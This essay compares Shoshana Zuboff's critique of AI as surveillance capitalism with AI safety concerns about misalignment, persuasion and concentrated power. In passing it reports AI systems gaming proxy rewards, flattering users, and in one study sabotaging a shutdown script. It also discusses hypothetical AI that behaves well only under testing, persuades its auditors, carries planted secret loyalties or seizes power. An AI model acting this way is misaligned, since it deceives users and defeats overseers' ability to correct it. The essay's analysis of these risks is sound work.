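# Shoshana Zuboff's critique of AI compared with AI safety and existential risk concerns

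## What Zuboff says about AI

Shoshana Zuboff (born 1951) is an American professor emerita at Harvard Business School who has written about computers and society since the 1980s. Her best-known book, *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), is about companies that collect data about people's lives and make money by predicting and influencing what those people do.

She regards artificial intelligence (AI) as a continuation of that business. Other critics expect AI systems to become very capable, and worry that these systems will pursue goals nobody intended and that people will lose control of them, perhaps permanently. AI safety is research and advocacy about severe harm from advanced AI, including loss of control. Much of it concerns alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend; a system that does otherwise is misaligned. The most extreme concern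 is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects.

AI ethics is research and advocacy about harm that AI does now, such as discrimination, surveillance and exploitation. The border between the two fields is blurry. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) want the debate to move away from speculation about far-future machines, but they also write that their organisation takes long-term risks seriously. In *AI going rogue?*, a review of the assumptions behind existential-risk arguments, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025) also want to shift attention from the worst imaginable outcome to how societies build AI into their institutions.

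### How surveillance capitalism works

Zuboff uses "surveillance capitalism" to mean an economic order that takes human experience as free raw material for predicting and shaping behaviour for profit. *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action* (Zuboff, 2019) traces it to a discovery at Google around 2001. From the start, the company had logged people's searches as a by-product of running a search engine. Its engineers came to see that the logs could improve the search results. User data then went back into improving the service for users, with nothing left over to sell. Zuboff calls this loop the "behavioral value reinvestment cycle" and writes of it almost with nostalgia.

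*Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy?* (Zuboff, 2022) recounts that when the dot-com crash came, Google's investors were threatening to leave and its founders had not yet found a way to make money from the search engine. Until then, advertisers had chosen the search pages on which their ads would appear. Google's data scientists then found signals in the stored logs that predicted how likely people were to click on an ad, the "click-through rate". Ads that people are likely to click on are worth more to advertisers. Google's revenue rose from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004, and outsiders learned of the increase only when the company went public that year.

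Zuboff credits this growth to the logs. Her figures do not separate the logs' contribution from that of Google's other inventions, and Eric Schmidt, then chief executive, gave much of the credit to the automated auctions in which advertisers bid for space. But the auctions and the predictions worked together, and she bases her theory on the predictions.

Zuboff's theory generalises the Google case. She uses "behavioural surplus" for data about people beyond what a company needs to provide its service. People give away much of it without knowing. Her book chapter *Caveat Usor* mentions whether someone uses exclamation marks, how saturated the colours in their photographs are, and the stoop of their shoulders as they walk. Companies feed the surplus into machine-learning systems to produce what she calls prediction products: calculations of what individuals and groups will do now, soon and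 later. They sell these in "behavioral futures markets", the first of which was online advertising.

In Zuboff's account, a person who uses a free service is only an input, as The Intercept (2019) put it when introducing an interview with her. She finds the common saying that the user is the product too mild. The product is a prediction about the user's future, and the buyer pays for it in order to alter that future. The user takes no part in the sale. A shop that knows who is about to buy running shoes can make an offer at the right moment, and a political campaign that knows who is wavering can send a well-timed message. Zuboff uses the term "instrumentarian power" for this ability to shape behaviour without violence, through digital systems and knowledge about people.

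Better predictions need more data, and more kinds of it, so companies that compete on prediction have a reason to keep collecting it in more places, first across the internet and then in cars and homes. Zuboff gives the example of Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, which collects data on how people live from the nearly 5,000 rooms of a Las Vegas resort and from the ceilings of new houses. The companies also have a reason to keep quiet about this collection. One of her better pieces of evidence is a Google patent application from 2003, which describes how to fill in a user's profile even where the user has left information out for privacy. She dislikes the phrase "attention economy" because a person who looks away from the screen still produces data.

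### The four stages, and where AI comes in

In her 2022 paper, Zuboff divides the two decades after Google's discovery into four stages. Each begins with a new economic operation. Companies then take over a function that Zuboff thinks belongs to democratic government, and society suffers a new harm.

| Stage | Economic operation | What companies come to govern | Harm to society |
|---|---|---|---|
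| 1. Commodification of human behaviour | Secret collection of human data on a massive scale | Rights to know about people's lives | Loss of privacy; "epistemic chaos", in which false information spreads freely |
| 2. Concentration of computational knowledge | Turning the data into knowledge with AI that a few firms own | What becomes knowledge, and who gets it | Epistemic inequality |
| 3. Remote behavioural actuation | Prompting people's actions from a distance | Individual and collective behaviour | "The artificial construction of reality" |
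| 4. Systemic dominance | Using control of digital infrastructure against governments | "The governance of governance" | "The desocialization of society" |

Each stage depends on the one before it. A company needs data to compute anything, and it needs the results to know whom to nudge and when. Zuboff's main example of the third stage is Donald Trump's 2016 election campaign. For the fourth she uses the Covid pandemic, when governments wanted phone apps to trace infections, and Apple and Google, which control the software on almost all phones, set the terms. In January 2023 an interviewer asked her whether the companies' design might simply have worked better than the centralised ones that European health officials preferred. She laughed at the idea, according to The Irish Times article *‘Privacy has been extinguished. It is now a zombie’*. The question is still fair, because her reading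 of the episode depends on the companies having used their position to overrule governments, whatever the merits of the design.

She describes the stages as ideal types, so a given company may be far along in one and hardly started in another.

AI already plays a small part in the first stage. Zuboff cites a 2016 Facebook document about the company's "AI Backbone", a system that took in trillions of data points a day and produced more than six million predictions a second. She treats AI as a subject of its own in stage two, where it is the means of producing knowledge. Behavioural data in bulk is useless to people until computers process it, and that takes data, machines and specialists on a scale that few organisations can afford.

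The paper gives figures for all of these. The best AI results in 2022 tended to depend on extra training data, which favours companies that already hold a lot of it. Google, Amazon and Microsoft own vast data centres and rent computing power to other AI developers. Between 2004 and 2018, more than 211 AI professors took full-time or part-time jobs in industry. In 2016, 57% of new American computer science PhDs went to companies and 11% went into tenure-track posts. Private investment in AI more than doubled in 2021, to $93.5 billion, while the number of newly funded AI companies fell from 1,051 in 2019 to 746.

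These numbers make it hard to dispute that a few companies control AI. The reason is less clear, because computing power and specialists are expensive and rich companies can pay for them, wherever their money came from. Zuboff argues that stage one supplied the money and data for stage two. This explanation fits Google and Facebook well, but it fits Microsoft and Apple less well because they earn most of their money from software and devices.

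Ownership matters to Zuboff because owners choose which questions to research. She quotes a researcher who contrasts what academics and a social network might ask about the same users. The academics might ask how social media changes the way people think, while the company might ask whether people who post sad things use the product for longer. Owners also advise governments. When the US Congress set up a commission on AI and national security in 2018, Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, became its chair, and 11 of the 13 members other than the chair and vice-chair were technology executives. The commission praised low regulation in its interim report.

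The harm of this stage is epistemic inequality, the gap between what a person can know and what can be known about that person. Zuboff illustrates it with the case of Mario Costeja González, a Spanish lawyer who had lost his home to foreclosure. Years after he settled the matter, a Google search for his name still brought up the foreclosure notice. In 2014 the European Union's Court of Justice ruled for him and established a "right to be forgotten". Zuboff thinks the court was deciding who holds the right to know about a man's past, and that it took this right from Google and gave it to him. In her view, most commentators, including Schmidt, were wrong to describe the case as a conflict between privacy and the public's right to know.

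### The puppet and the puppet master

Zuboff's critique does not make her an opponent of AI as a technology. In her 2019 article, she writes, "The economic orientation is the puppet master; technology is the puppet." She argues that surveillance capitalism depends on algorithms, sensors and machine intelligence but is distinct from them. In her view, one can imagine digital technology without surveillance capitalism, but not the reverse.

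She illustrates the claim with a remark from 2009, after the public learned that Google kept people's search histories indefinitely. Schmidt said that search engines retain this information for some time. Zuboff replies that surveillance capitalism retains it, not search engines. A search engine could delete its logs every night and still find web pages. Keeping them was a business decision, but Schmidt's wording made it sound like part of how search engines work.

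Zuboff applies the same reasoning to AI in the workplace. Drawing on the economist Daron Acemoglu, she blames employers for the damage automation does to wages and skills, because they choose to use AI to monitor and replace workers when they could use it to enrich the work. In the Irish Times interview, she acknowledged that data and prediction could serve the common good under different rules. In her view, people created the economic order, so legislatures can restrain it or, as she would prefer, abolish its core practices.

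### What she has said since ChatGPT

The 2022 paper came out that November, days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Two months later Zuboff told The Irish Times that the chatbot had "shaken us up" and had forced people to see how far AI had come "with virtually no law and democratic governance" to shape it. She argued that its development had relied on stealing human data, a charge she had long made against Google. She had hopes for the European Union's AI Act, then a proposal, as the first law to assert democratic control over how people apply AI.

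Later in 2023 she appeared on the Harvard podcast *Justice Matters*. Harvard Kennedy School lists "the implications of AI" and ChatGPT among the topics discussed but does not report what she said about them.

Zuboff made her most direct statement about AI in a December 2025 interview with the Spanish newspaper El País (Nagovitch, 2025, *Shoshana Zuboff, philosopher*): "AI is surveillance capitalism continuing to evolve and expand". She also praised the European Union's efforts to curb the big technology companies and urged it not to give way to pressure from Trump.

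Zuboff developed her theory from advertising, and only some of it transfers easily to AI. Developers trained their chatbots on enormous quantities of human writing and images, mostly without asking, and a handful of firms own the computing power. The sale of predictions is harder to find. Someone who pays for a chatbot subscription is the customer, whereas in Zuboff's account of Google the user was never the customer. The giants she named in 2022 were Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft, not OpenAI or Anthropic. Her account would still apply to a chatbot company that collected what people type and used it to predict or steer them.

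A search of Zuboff's papers and interviews found no direct statement on the central fears of AI safety, which are misaligned AI, superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and human extinction. She uses the word "existential" in a different sense in the 2022 paper, where she describes democracy as an existential threat to surveillance capitalism because only democratic governments have the power to abolish it. In *Big data is watching you*, an introduction to a series of essays by Harvard fellows, she ranks the contest between democracy and surveillance capitalism "among the most fundamental global challenges of our time", but she does not compare it with the dangers that concern AI safety researchers.

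In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) names Zuboff as one of two thinkers who believe that talk of an imminent superintelligent takeover diverts attention from the concentration of economic and computing power. He cites a July 2025 interview in a publication called Philonomist, but he quotes no full sentence from it, and a search did not find the interview. Until it is found, it is safer to attribute this opinion to El Louadi than to Zuboff.

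Zuboff had hoped to publish a book about AI in 2026, which might settle the question, but by early December it had not appeared. Pobedonostsev's *The Anti-Democratic Counterrevolution of Surveillance Capitalism* reviews a different work, a 2025 Russian volume with the same title as the 2022 paper. Booksellers list a new, still untitled book by Zuboff. Blackwell's once gave its publication date as 24 September 2026, but her British publisher, Profile Books, has since listed it for 18 March 2027, and the Swedish shop Akademibokhandeln for 6 May. The publisher's description is about surveillance capitalism and democracy and does not mention AI.

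## Concerns that Zuboff and AI safety researchers share

Zuboff describes Facebook as a system that became good at increasing a metric and did damage that its designers had not asked for. AI safety researchers worry about the same kind of failure, which they call misalignment, in systems far more capable than a news feed.

### How an AI system could acquire the wrong goals

Developers cannot write down everything people want from an AI system, so they train it on a measurable stand-in, called a proxy. For chatbots, one proxy is the approval of human raters. Training strengthens any behavior that raises the score, including flattery, because raters tend to like answers that agree with them.

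A better proxy would not remove the problem, because a system can learn a goal that only coincided with the proxy during training. Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed this in 2022 with a simple video game, CoinRun. They trained an AI player on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the player often ran past it to the right-hand end, dodging obstacles as skilfully as before. It had learned to go right, which could not be detected from its training scores.

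This is harmless in a video game because someone notices and retrains the system. The fear about more capable systems rests on "instrumental convergence", an idea that Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom developed. (The term is unrelated to Zuboff's "instrumentarian" power.) A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running, keeps its goal unchanged and has plenty of money and computing power. A system that plans well could therefore resist correction and gather resources even if nobody had designed it to preserve itself. It could also behave well in tests if it could work out that bad behaviour would lead to retraining.

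The evidence for resistance is weaker than the evidence for bad proxies. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, found that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes sabotaged a shutdown script and carried on with maths problems. Critics replied that conflicting instructions might simply have confused the model.

### Clicks as a proxy

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, applies the argument about proxies to social media in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). In his example, a feed's learning algorithm earns a reward for every click. It can raise its score by learning what each user likes, but also by turning the user into someone whose clicks are easier to predict. Russell suggests that people with extreme political views are more predictable. If so, the algorithm could push users toward such views without representing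 what a political view is.

In a hypothetical example, a user sees 10 items a day and clicks on 10% of them. After the feed shows this user angry content for 30 days, the click rate rises to 20%.

| What the feed does | Clicks, days 1–30 | Clicks, days 31–60 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the user unchanged | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Shows angry content | 30 | 60 | 90 |

The feed gains nothing in the first month. Even if the user clicked on nothing in that month, the feed would still get as many clicks over the 60 days as it would have without the strategy. But the strategy works only for an algorithm that takes account of clicks weeks ahead. An algorithm that ranks each item by the chance of an immediate click is not rewarded for changing users over a month, although it might change them by accident. Russell's argument is therefore stronger for some feeds than for others, and outsiders seldom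 know which type of algorithm a feed uses.

Zuboff would ask who profits from the extra 30 clicks, while an alignment researcher would ask why clicks were used as a proxy for the user's interests at all.

Her own example is Facebook's redesign of its News Feed in 2018. Mark Zuckerberg said the new version would favour friends and family and improve people's well-being. But according to internal documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen made public in 2021, Facebook changed the feed because comments and other signs of engagement had been falling. As Zuboff recounts, the new algorithm gave posts points for likes, shares, comments and angry reactions, and spread the highest-scoring posts most widely. Many of these were hateful, false or divisive. By that summer the decline in engagement had slowed and in some cases reversed, while surveys found that the feed was making users feel worse.

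Zuboff uses the term "radical indifference" for a system's lack of concern for what its content or effects mean to people, so long as its operations succeed. An alignment researcher would recognise this as the problem of a badly chosen proxy. In Facebook's case, though, the company never lost control of News Feed. In April 2019 one of its data scientists proposed a way to limit posts that users had reshared in long chains, which had worked in tests on political and health information. Zuckerberg declined because he feared losing "positive" engagement. The case is good evidence about proxies, but it doesn't show much about systems that resist correction.

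### How well manipulation works

Zuboff's main evidence that companies can steer behaviour is Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. Channel 4 News, a British broadcaster, obtained the campaign's database, which held details of almost 200 million American voters. The campaign had applied the label "deterrence" to people it hoped would not vote, including 3.5 million Black citizens. In Wisconsin, Black people made up 5.4% of the population but 17% of the deterrence group. The campaign sent the deterrence group Facebook ads attacking Hillary Clinton, in nearly six million versions.

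Black turnout then fell from a record 66.6% in 2012 to 59.6%. Zuboff adds that it fell 5.3 percentage points in swing states, where the campaign had reportedly concentrated its targeting, and 4.3 points elsewhere. In one mostly Black precinct in Milwaukee, the campaign had marked 636 of 1,440 potential voters for deterrence, and only 206 of those 636 voted. She concludes that surveillance capitalism "tipped the scales for Trump".

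These figures cannot show that, because some fall in Black turnout from its 2012 record was likely without Barack Obama on the ballot. JBHE's *No Surprise That Black Voting Rates Dipped in 2016* (2017) reports that in 2012 Black Americans voted at a higher rate than white Americans for the first time in the country's history. KSL's *Number of Hispanic, Asian-American voters increased in 2016* reports that Black turnout returned to about its 2004 level.

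The swing-state comparison in *Why did Trump win?* (McElwee, Rhodes and colleagues, 2017) weakens Zuboff's case more than it supports it. Turnout fell almost as much in states where the campaign had little reason to advertise. If the ads caused the whole difference between the two groups of states, they account for one percentage point of the fall. The falls in Michigan and Wisconsin were much larger, at more than 12 points, but Wisconsin had also begun to enforce a strict voter-ID law after 2012. The Milwaukee figures do not show how many of the 636 people saw the ads, or how many would have voted without them.

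In census data, the share of Black American nonvoters who said they disliked the candidates or the issues rose from about 3% to about 20%. Successful attack ads could explain the increase, but so could a preference for Obama over Clinton.

*Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (Kim, Dahlke and colleagues, January 2026) provides better evidence on ads of this kind. About 13,500 Americans had installed an app that recorded the ads they saw in the six weeks before the 2016 election. The researchers matched these records with official voting records and compared people who had seen ads meant to discourage voting with people who had not, balancing the two groups on 35 characteristics. Turnout was 65.89% among those who had seen the ads and 67.75% among those who had not, a gap of 1.86 percentage points. The estimates were much larger but less precise for non-white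 voters in the areas where the ads were concentrated.

This study still does not test the Trump campaign, because all the ads came from groups that had filed no reports with the election authorities, including a Russian disinformation outfit. Kim and colleagues also did not run an experiment, and the gap was not statistically significant when they compared the exposed group only with people who had seen other political ads, or only with people who had seen none. Their estimate of 4.7 million lost votes is unreliable because it is about 1.86% of all American adults, most of whom probably never saw such an ad.

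Cory Doctorow, a science fiction writer and digital rights campaigner, thinks that Zuboff takes the industry's boasts at face value. In a summary of his book *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* for Boing Boing (2020), he writes that he does not believe big tech used big data to build "a mind-control ray to sell us fidget spinners". In a talk that EFF (2021) announced, he argued that the companies' evidence for their psychological tricks is internal research that is hard to tell from marketing. Zuboff's case about Trump's 2016 campaign is open to this objection. She quotes Brad Parscale, who ran the digital campaign, and Andrew Bosworth, a Facebook executive who called it the best digital ad campaign he had ever seen. Both men had an interest in believing that the ads worked.

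Doctorow thinks the companies are harmful, but he attributes their influence to monopoly. If the dominant search engine gives a wrong answer, people believe it because they look nowhere else. People stay on Facebook because their friends are there. In *Cory Doctorow on The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2020) wrote of surveillance and monopoly, "I think it's both."

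In *Digital life doesn't have to be this way*, Larkin (2026) reports Doctorow's similar warning that talk of AI changing the world, for good or ill, may miss the real risks. More recent evidence on persuasion, however, weakens the sceptics' case.

### What the chatbot experiments found

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on 707 political issues, in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The average version of the chatbot moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group, and the researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move it by 15.9. In a follow-up with one of the models, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a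 month.

The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Knowledge of the person hardly helped, as personalisation added 0.43 points on average and never more than one. This is a problem for Zuboff's view that companies' power over people comes from intimate knowledge of them.

The experiments do not refute Zuboff. The models had each person's opening opinion and the reasons for it, and in some versions nine facts such as age and party. None had years of records of the person's searches and movements. A chatbot also learns about people as they talk, whether or not it already has data on them. In addition, companies use personal data to decide whom to approach and when, and the experiments varied neither. For example, a campaign that knows who is wavering can save its 10-minute conversations for those people.

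If a chatbot can persuade strangers without personal data about them, people who never built a surveillance business can use one too. Hackenburg and colleagues took a small, freely available model and added a second model to choose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies. The small model's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9, level with a version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. Across the freely available models they treated this way, selecting replies for persuasion also lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points, which is a small but clear case of the proxy problem.

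*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations, that tested AI against people who are good at persuasion. The debaters included four world champions, who had three weeks' notice and paid time to prepare. Some later returned for coaching and practised against the AI that had beaten them.

| Persuader | Change in opinion, compared with control (points) |
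|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The AI also raised more money than professional fundraisers. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and a conversation with the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for the fundraisers. The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes, because it did no better than the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to human speed and length. People were also poor at spotting falsehoods, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

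Most of the effect on opinion had worn off when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The participants were also paid volunteers who typically spent 14 minutes on a conversation, and few voters will give a campaign's chatbot that long.

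Doctorow's doubts about the ads of 2016 were reasonable, but they do not apply to chatbots. How much it matters that the persuasive effect fades depends on the decision. A conversation in spring may have little effect on a vote in winter. Hackenburg and colleagues also mention the possibility that a misaligned AI could persuade the people whose job is to audit it. That effect would need to last only through the audit. They also have a worry close to Zuboff's, that even if everyone could use the most persuasive systems, the companies that make them would decide which positions the systems will argue for.

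### Losing influence without a takeover

Some AI safety researchers now worry about gradual disempowerment, a process as quiet as instrumentarian power. Humans would lose influence over society as they came to rely on AI step by step, without a sudden takeover.

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) observe in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, that need shrinks. A firm that keeps its human staff loses business to firms that replace theirs, and a government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to care whether its citizens are content. No AI system has to be hostile for this to happen, and each person who hands over a task may be making a sensible choice. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*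 (2025) describes one such path, which ends with people who have lost their jobs to AI unable to afford the basics.

In both accounts, people lose control of their lives while daily life looks much the same. But surveillance capitalism needs people with wages to spend on what companies sell, while the danger in gradual disempowerment is that nobody needs people. Zuboff can also always name someone who gains from steering people's behavior. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, there may eventually be no such person, because executives and ministers could come to depend on AI systems as much as everyone else.

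*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that these scenarios rest on a weak assumption, that AI will progress without interruption while people lose influence. People might strike or vote against the change while strikes and votes still have an effect. Kulveit and colleagues want societies to limit AI's growing influence before people lose that power. Zuboff would presumably agree, since she insists that nothing about surveillance capitalism is inevitable.

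### Power in a few hands

Zuboff's "fusion scenario" is a merger of state and corporate surveillance. Governments want information about people, and technology companies have it. Most of her examples had already happened by 2022. Amazon admitted giving data from its Ring doorbells to the police without a warrant or the owners' consent. Police forces and other agencies bought location data that phone apps had collected. After several American states banned abortion, newspapers advised women to hide their digital traces, because prosecutors could seek evidence from technology companies.

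Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, consider the more drastic possibility that a handful of people could use advanced AI to seize a country. According to the summary, even dictators today rely on others to stay in power. Soldiers can refuse to shoot and officials can stall. AI systems that replaced them might be loyal to one leader, or carry a secret loyalty that someone planted before the army or the government began to use them. A few officials could also keep the strongest systems to themselves. The report lists persuasion among the dangerous abilities, alongside weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. AI is already more persuasive than human experts in written conversation.

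Zuboff is concerned with how much the powerful know about everyone else, while Davidson and colleagues worry that the powerful will need fewer people's cooperation. The two dangers would reinforce each other, because a government with both advantages could find out who was organising against it and arrest them without relying on soldiers who might refuse.

An AI system that helps its owner stage a coup is doing what its user intends, so it is aligned in the usual sense. Better alignment would not prevent such a coup and might make it easier. The concern that Davidson and colleagues raise is therefore closer to Zuboff's than to the classic concern about a machine with the wrong goals, although the two dangers may be hard to separate in practice. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong argued that people who used AI to seize power would have to trust it and could not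 easily use other humans to keep it in check. A misaligned system could then take power for itself.

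## Where they disagree about cause, timing and remedy

Zuboff and an AI safety researcher could agree that an AI system is harming people and still disagree about what to change. She would ask how its owner makes money, while the researcher would ask how its developers trained it and whether anyone could correct it. Two imaginary cases help separate these explanations. Zuboff has not discussed either, so any answer on her behalf is an inference from her theory.

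### Two tests of cause

Suppose a public laboratory with no profit motive builds a highly capable AI system. A safety researcher would still expect the danger to remain, because the argument about proxies and misalignment depends on how developers train a system, not on who pays them. The laboratory might test for longer if no competitor was about to release a rival product, but it would still have to train on a proxy.

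Zuboff's theory, by contrast, attributes the danger to surveillance capitalism more than to the technology itself. In a 2019 article, she compares technology to bone and muscle, and surveillance capitalism to the soft tissue that directs them. A public laboratory that surveillance capitalism did not direct would have no predictions to sell. She would not call every public laboratory safe, since she also criticises the Chinese state's use of digital systems for authoritarian rule. Presumably she would ask which government ran the laboratory and what it wanted to know about its citizens. But her theory is of little use for analysing a system that escapes the control of a well-meaning government.

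Something like this test took place in 2016, when OpenAI was a non-profit with no product to sell. In *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild*, its researchers Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an AI player they had trained on a boat-racing game, using the game's score as the proxy for racing well. The player circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but on average it scored about 20% more than human players. No customer or advertiser was involved. OpenAI's later history fits Zuboff's argument better, because the laboratory set up a profit-making arm in 2019 to pay for computing power.

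On Zuboff's theory, if a surveillance company owned a system that obeyed it perfectly, the harm would remain and probably grow, because the company could predict and steer people more effectively. An obedient system would also be useful to people with political aims. Zuboff told the journalist Julia Angwin that politicians, oligarchs or anyone else with enough knowledge and money can lease the commercial apparatus and use it for political ends.

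Few safety researchers care only about loss of control, because the field also worries about coups and concentrated power. Those who do would have to say that this company had solved the problem, but because they are few, the second test divides the two sides less than the first. Their main disagreement about cause is over the public laboratory.

### Indifference without malice

Zuboff's concept of radical indifference resembles a claim safety researchers often make, that a system can be dangerous without malice. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued in 2008 that an AI could kill people without hating them, because it had another use for their atoms.

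Zuboff's critique and the safety argument differ on where the indifference comes from. Zuboff traces it to Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory in 1948. Shannon set aside the meaning of messages because an engineer can transmit a signal accurately without understanding it. That was sensible for telephone lines, but Zuboff argues that Facebook applied the same principle to human conversation, where checking for truth would have restricted the flow of data. She quotes a leaked memo in which Facebook executive Andrew Bosworth accepted that someone might die in a terrorist attack and still called connecting more people "*de facto* good". In her account, the owners are as indifferent as the machine and profit from that indifference. In the safety argument, the owners may care a great deal and still fail to build a system that does what they want.

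Chatbots make part of Zuboff's explanation look dated. She describes Facebook's systems as blind to meaning, but a chatbot has to interpret what people write to be useful, and has to interpret it well to flatter them successfully. A system can work out what would be good for a user and still do something else that training rewarded, so better understanding alone will not fix this kind of indifference.

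Zuboff writes of mechanisms that are "misaligned to their task". She is discussing a 2021 document in which Facebook's privacy engineers admitted that they lacked adequate control over how their systems used data, and so could not promise regulators to keep particular data out of particular uses. One item used for targeting ads, whether a user had moved to another city, drew on about 6,000 data tables. The engineers compared their task to getting ink back out of a lake.

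This is a kind of loss of control, but nothing in the system was pursuing a goal or resisting correction. Data flowed freely through it, as Facebook had designed it to. Zuboff uses "misaligned" in the everyday sense, to mean that the mechanisms suited Facebook's business but not the job lawmakers had in mind. An alignment researcher uses the word for a system that fails its own developers or users.

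### Flattery and advertising

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery before release, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The company released it based on those users' reactions, completed the rollout on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

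OpenAI trusted users' approval over its testers' doubts, much as Zuboff would expect. But its account does not mention revenue, and within days it withdrew the version that users had liked. The case is also awkward for her theory because the update went wrong without anyone selling predictions. OpenAI was using feedback from users to improve the service for them, which is the "behavioral value reinvestment cycle" that she admires in the early Google.

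Advertising in ChatGPT fits her theory better. OpenAI launched its ad platform in February 2026, and by October more than 100,000 advertisers were using it, up from 20,000 in late August, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026) reports that a language model interprets what the user wants over several turns of conversation, and an auction helps decide which ads appear. Google used search logs in a similar way in the early 2000s, but people tell a chatbot much more than they type into a search box.

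The system that selects ChatGPT's ads is separate from the one that writes its replies, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). That separation is a business decision that OpenAI could reverse. Google's founders warned in 1998 that advertising would bias search engines, and they began selling ads about two years later.

When Meta, Facebook's owner, uses chatbot conversations to target ads, it is practising surveillance capitalism as Zuboff defines it, with AI as a new source of data for its existing advertising business. On 1 October 2025 Meta announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with Meta AI to choose the posts and ads they see. Someone who asked about hiking might see ads for boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about subjects such as religion, health and politics to target ads, and it initially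 left out the European Union, Britain and South Korea. Users elsewhere could opt out only by not using the chatbot.

### Who pays for AI

Advertising is still a small part of the business at the leading laboratories. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put ChatGPT's ad revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion at the end of August. The rate rose from $2 billion before the holidays to $3 billion after a spike on Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). Even $3 billion is only about 6% of OpenAI's total revenue, which was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

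Most of the rest comes from subscriptions and business customers. Blake (2026) reports in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* that businesses supplied more than half of OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of the year and has no plan to sell ads, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*. An estimate in eMarketer's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* puts enterprise clients at about 80% of Anthropic's business.

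A firm that pays for AI to write its software is an ordinary customer. If that AI turns out to be dangerous, Zuboff's theory about selling predictions of people's behaviour will not explain why. She could fairly reply that revenue is a poor measure of reach, because ads help to pay for the free version of ChatGPT, which has far more users than the paid ones. She could also point out that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, three of the five giants she named in 2022, profit from Anthropic, which sells no ads. Rijo reports that Anthropic owes them at least $269 billion for computing power.

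### Evidence for a technical cause

The business model alone does not seem to determine how an AI system behaves. OpenAI replaced its April 2025 update to GPT-4o with an earlier version that gave more balanced replies, although both versions had the same owner and the same business behind them. In its early assessment, OpenAI attributed the difference to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial on its own.

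This comparison is only suggestive. A company may choose its reward signals to promote growth, which would make the cause of the flattery commercial. A proper test would be to train the same model under different commercial incentives. Flattery is also very different from escaping human control.

### Morozov's objection

Evgeny Morozov, a Belarusian writer on technology and politics, thinks Zuboff has mistaken ordinary capitalism for a deviant form of it. In *Capitalism's New Clothes* (2019), he complains that her book emphasises surveillance at the expense of capitalism. According to a Spanish summary of the same title (cristobalrn, 2021), Zuboff learned from the business historian Alfred Chandler to study how individual firms adapt, so she treats capitalism's evils as avoidable results of how particular firms organise themselves and misses the pressure for profit on all of them. She had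 once hoped that Apple would lead the way to a better capitalism. The historian Lipartito similarly faults her for ignoring how long surveillance has been part of capitalism.

Rob Lucas argues in New Left Review that behavioural surplus can't be separated from the data used to improve a service, because the same logs can improve a search engine and target its ads. He also observes that advertising is a cost to the companies that buy it, so its growth depends on profits made elsewhere, which limits its power to drive the whole economy. A company that sells AI to do people's jobs may be less limited, because it can charge for work that its customers used to pay wages for.

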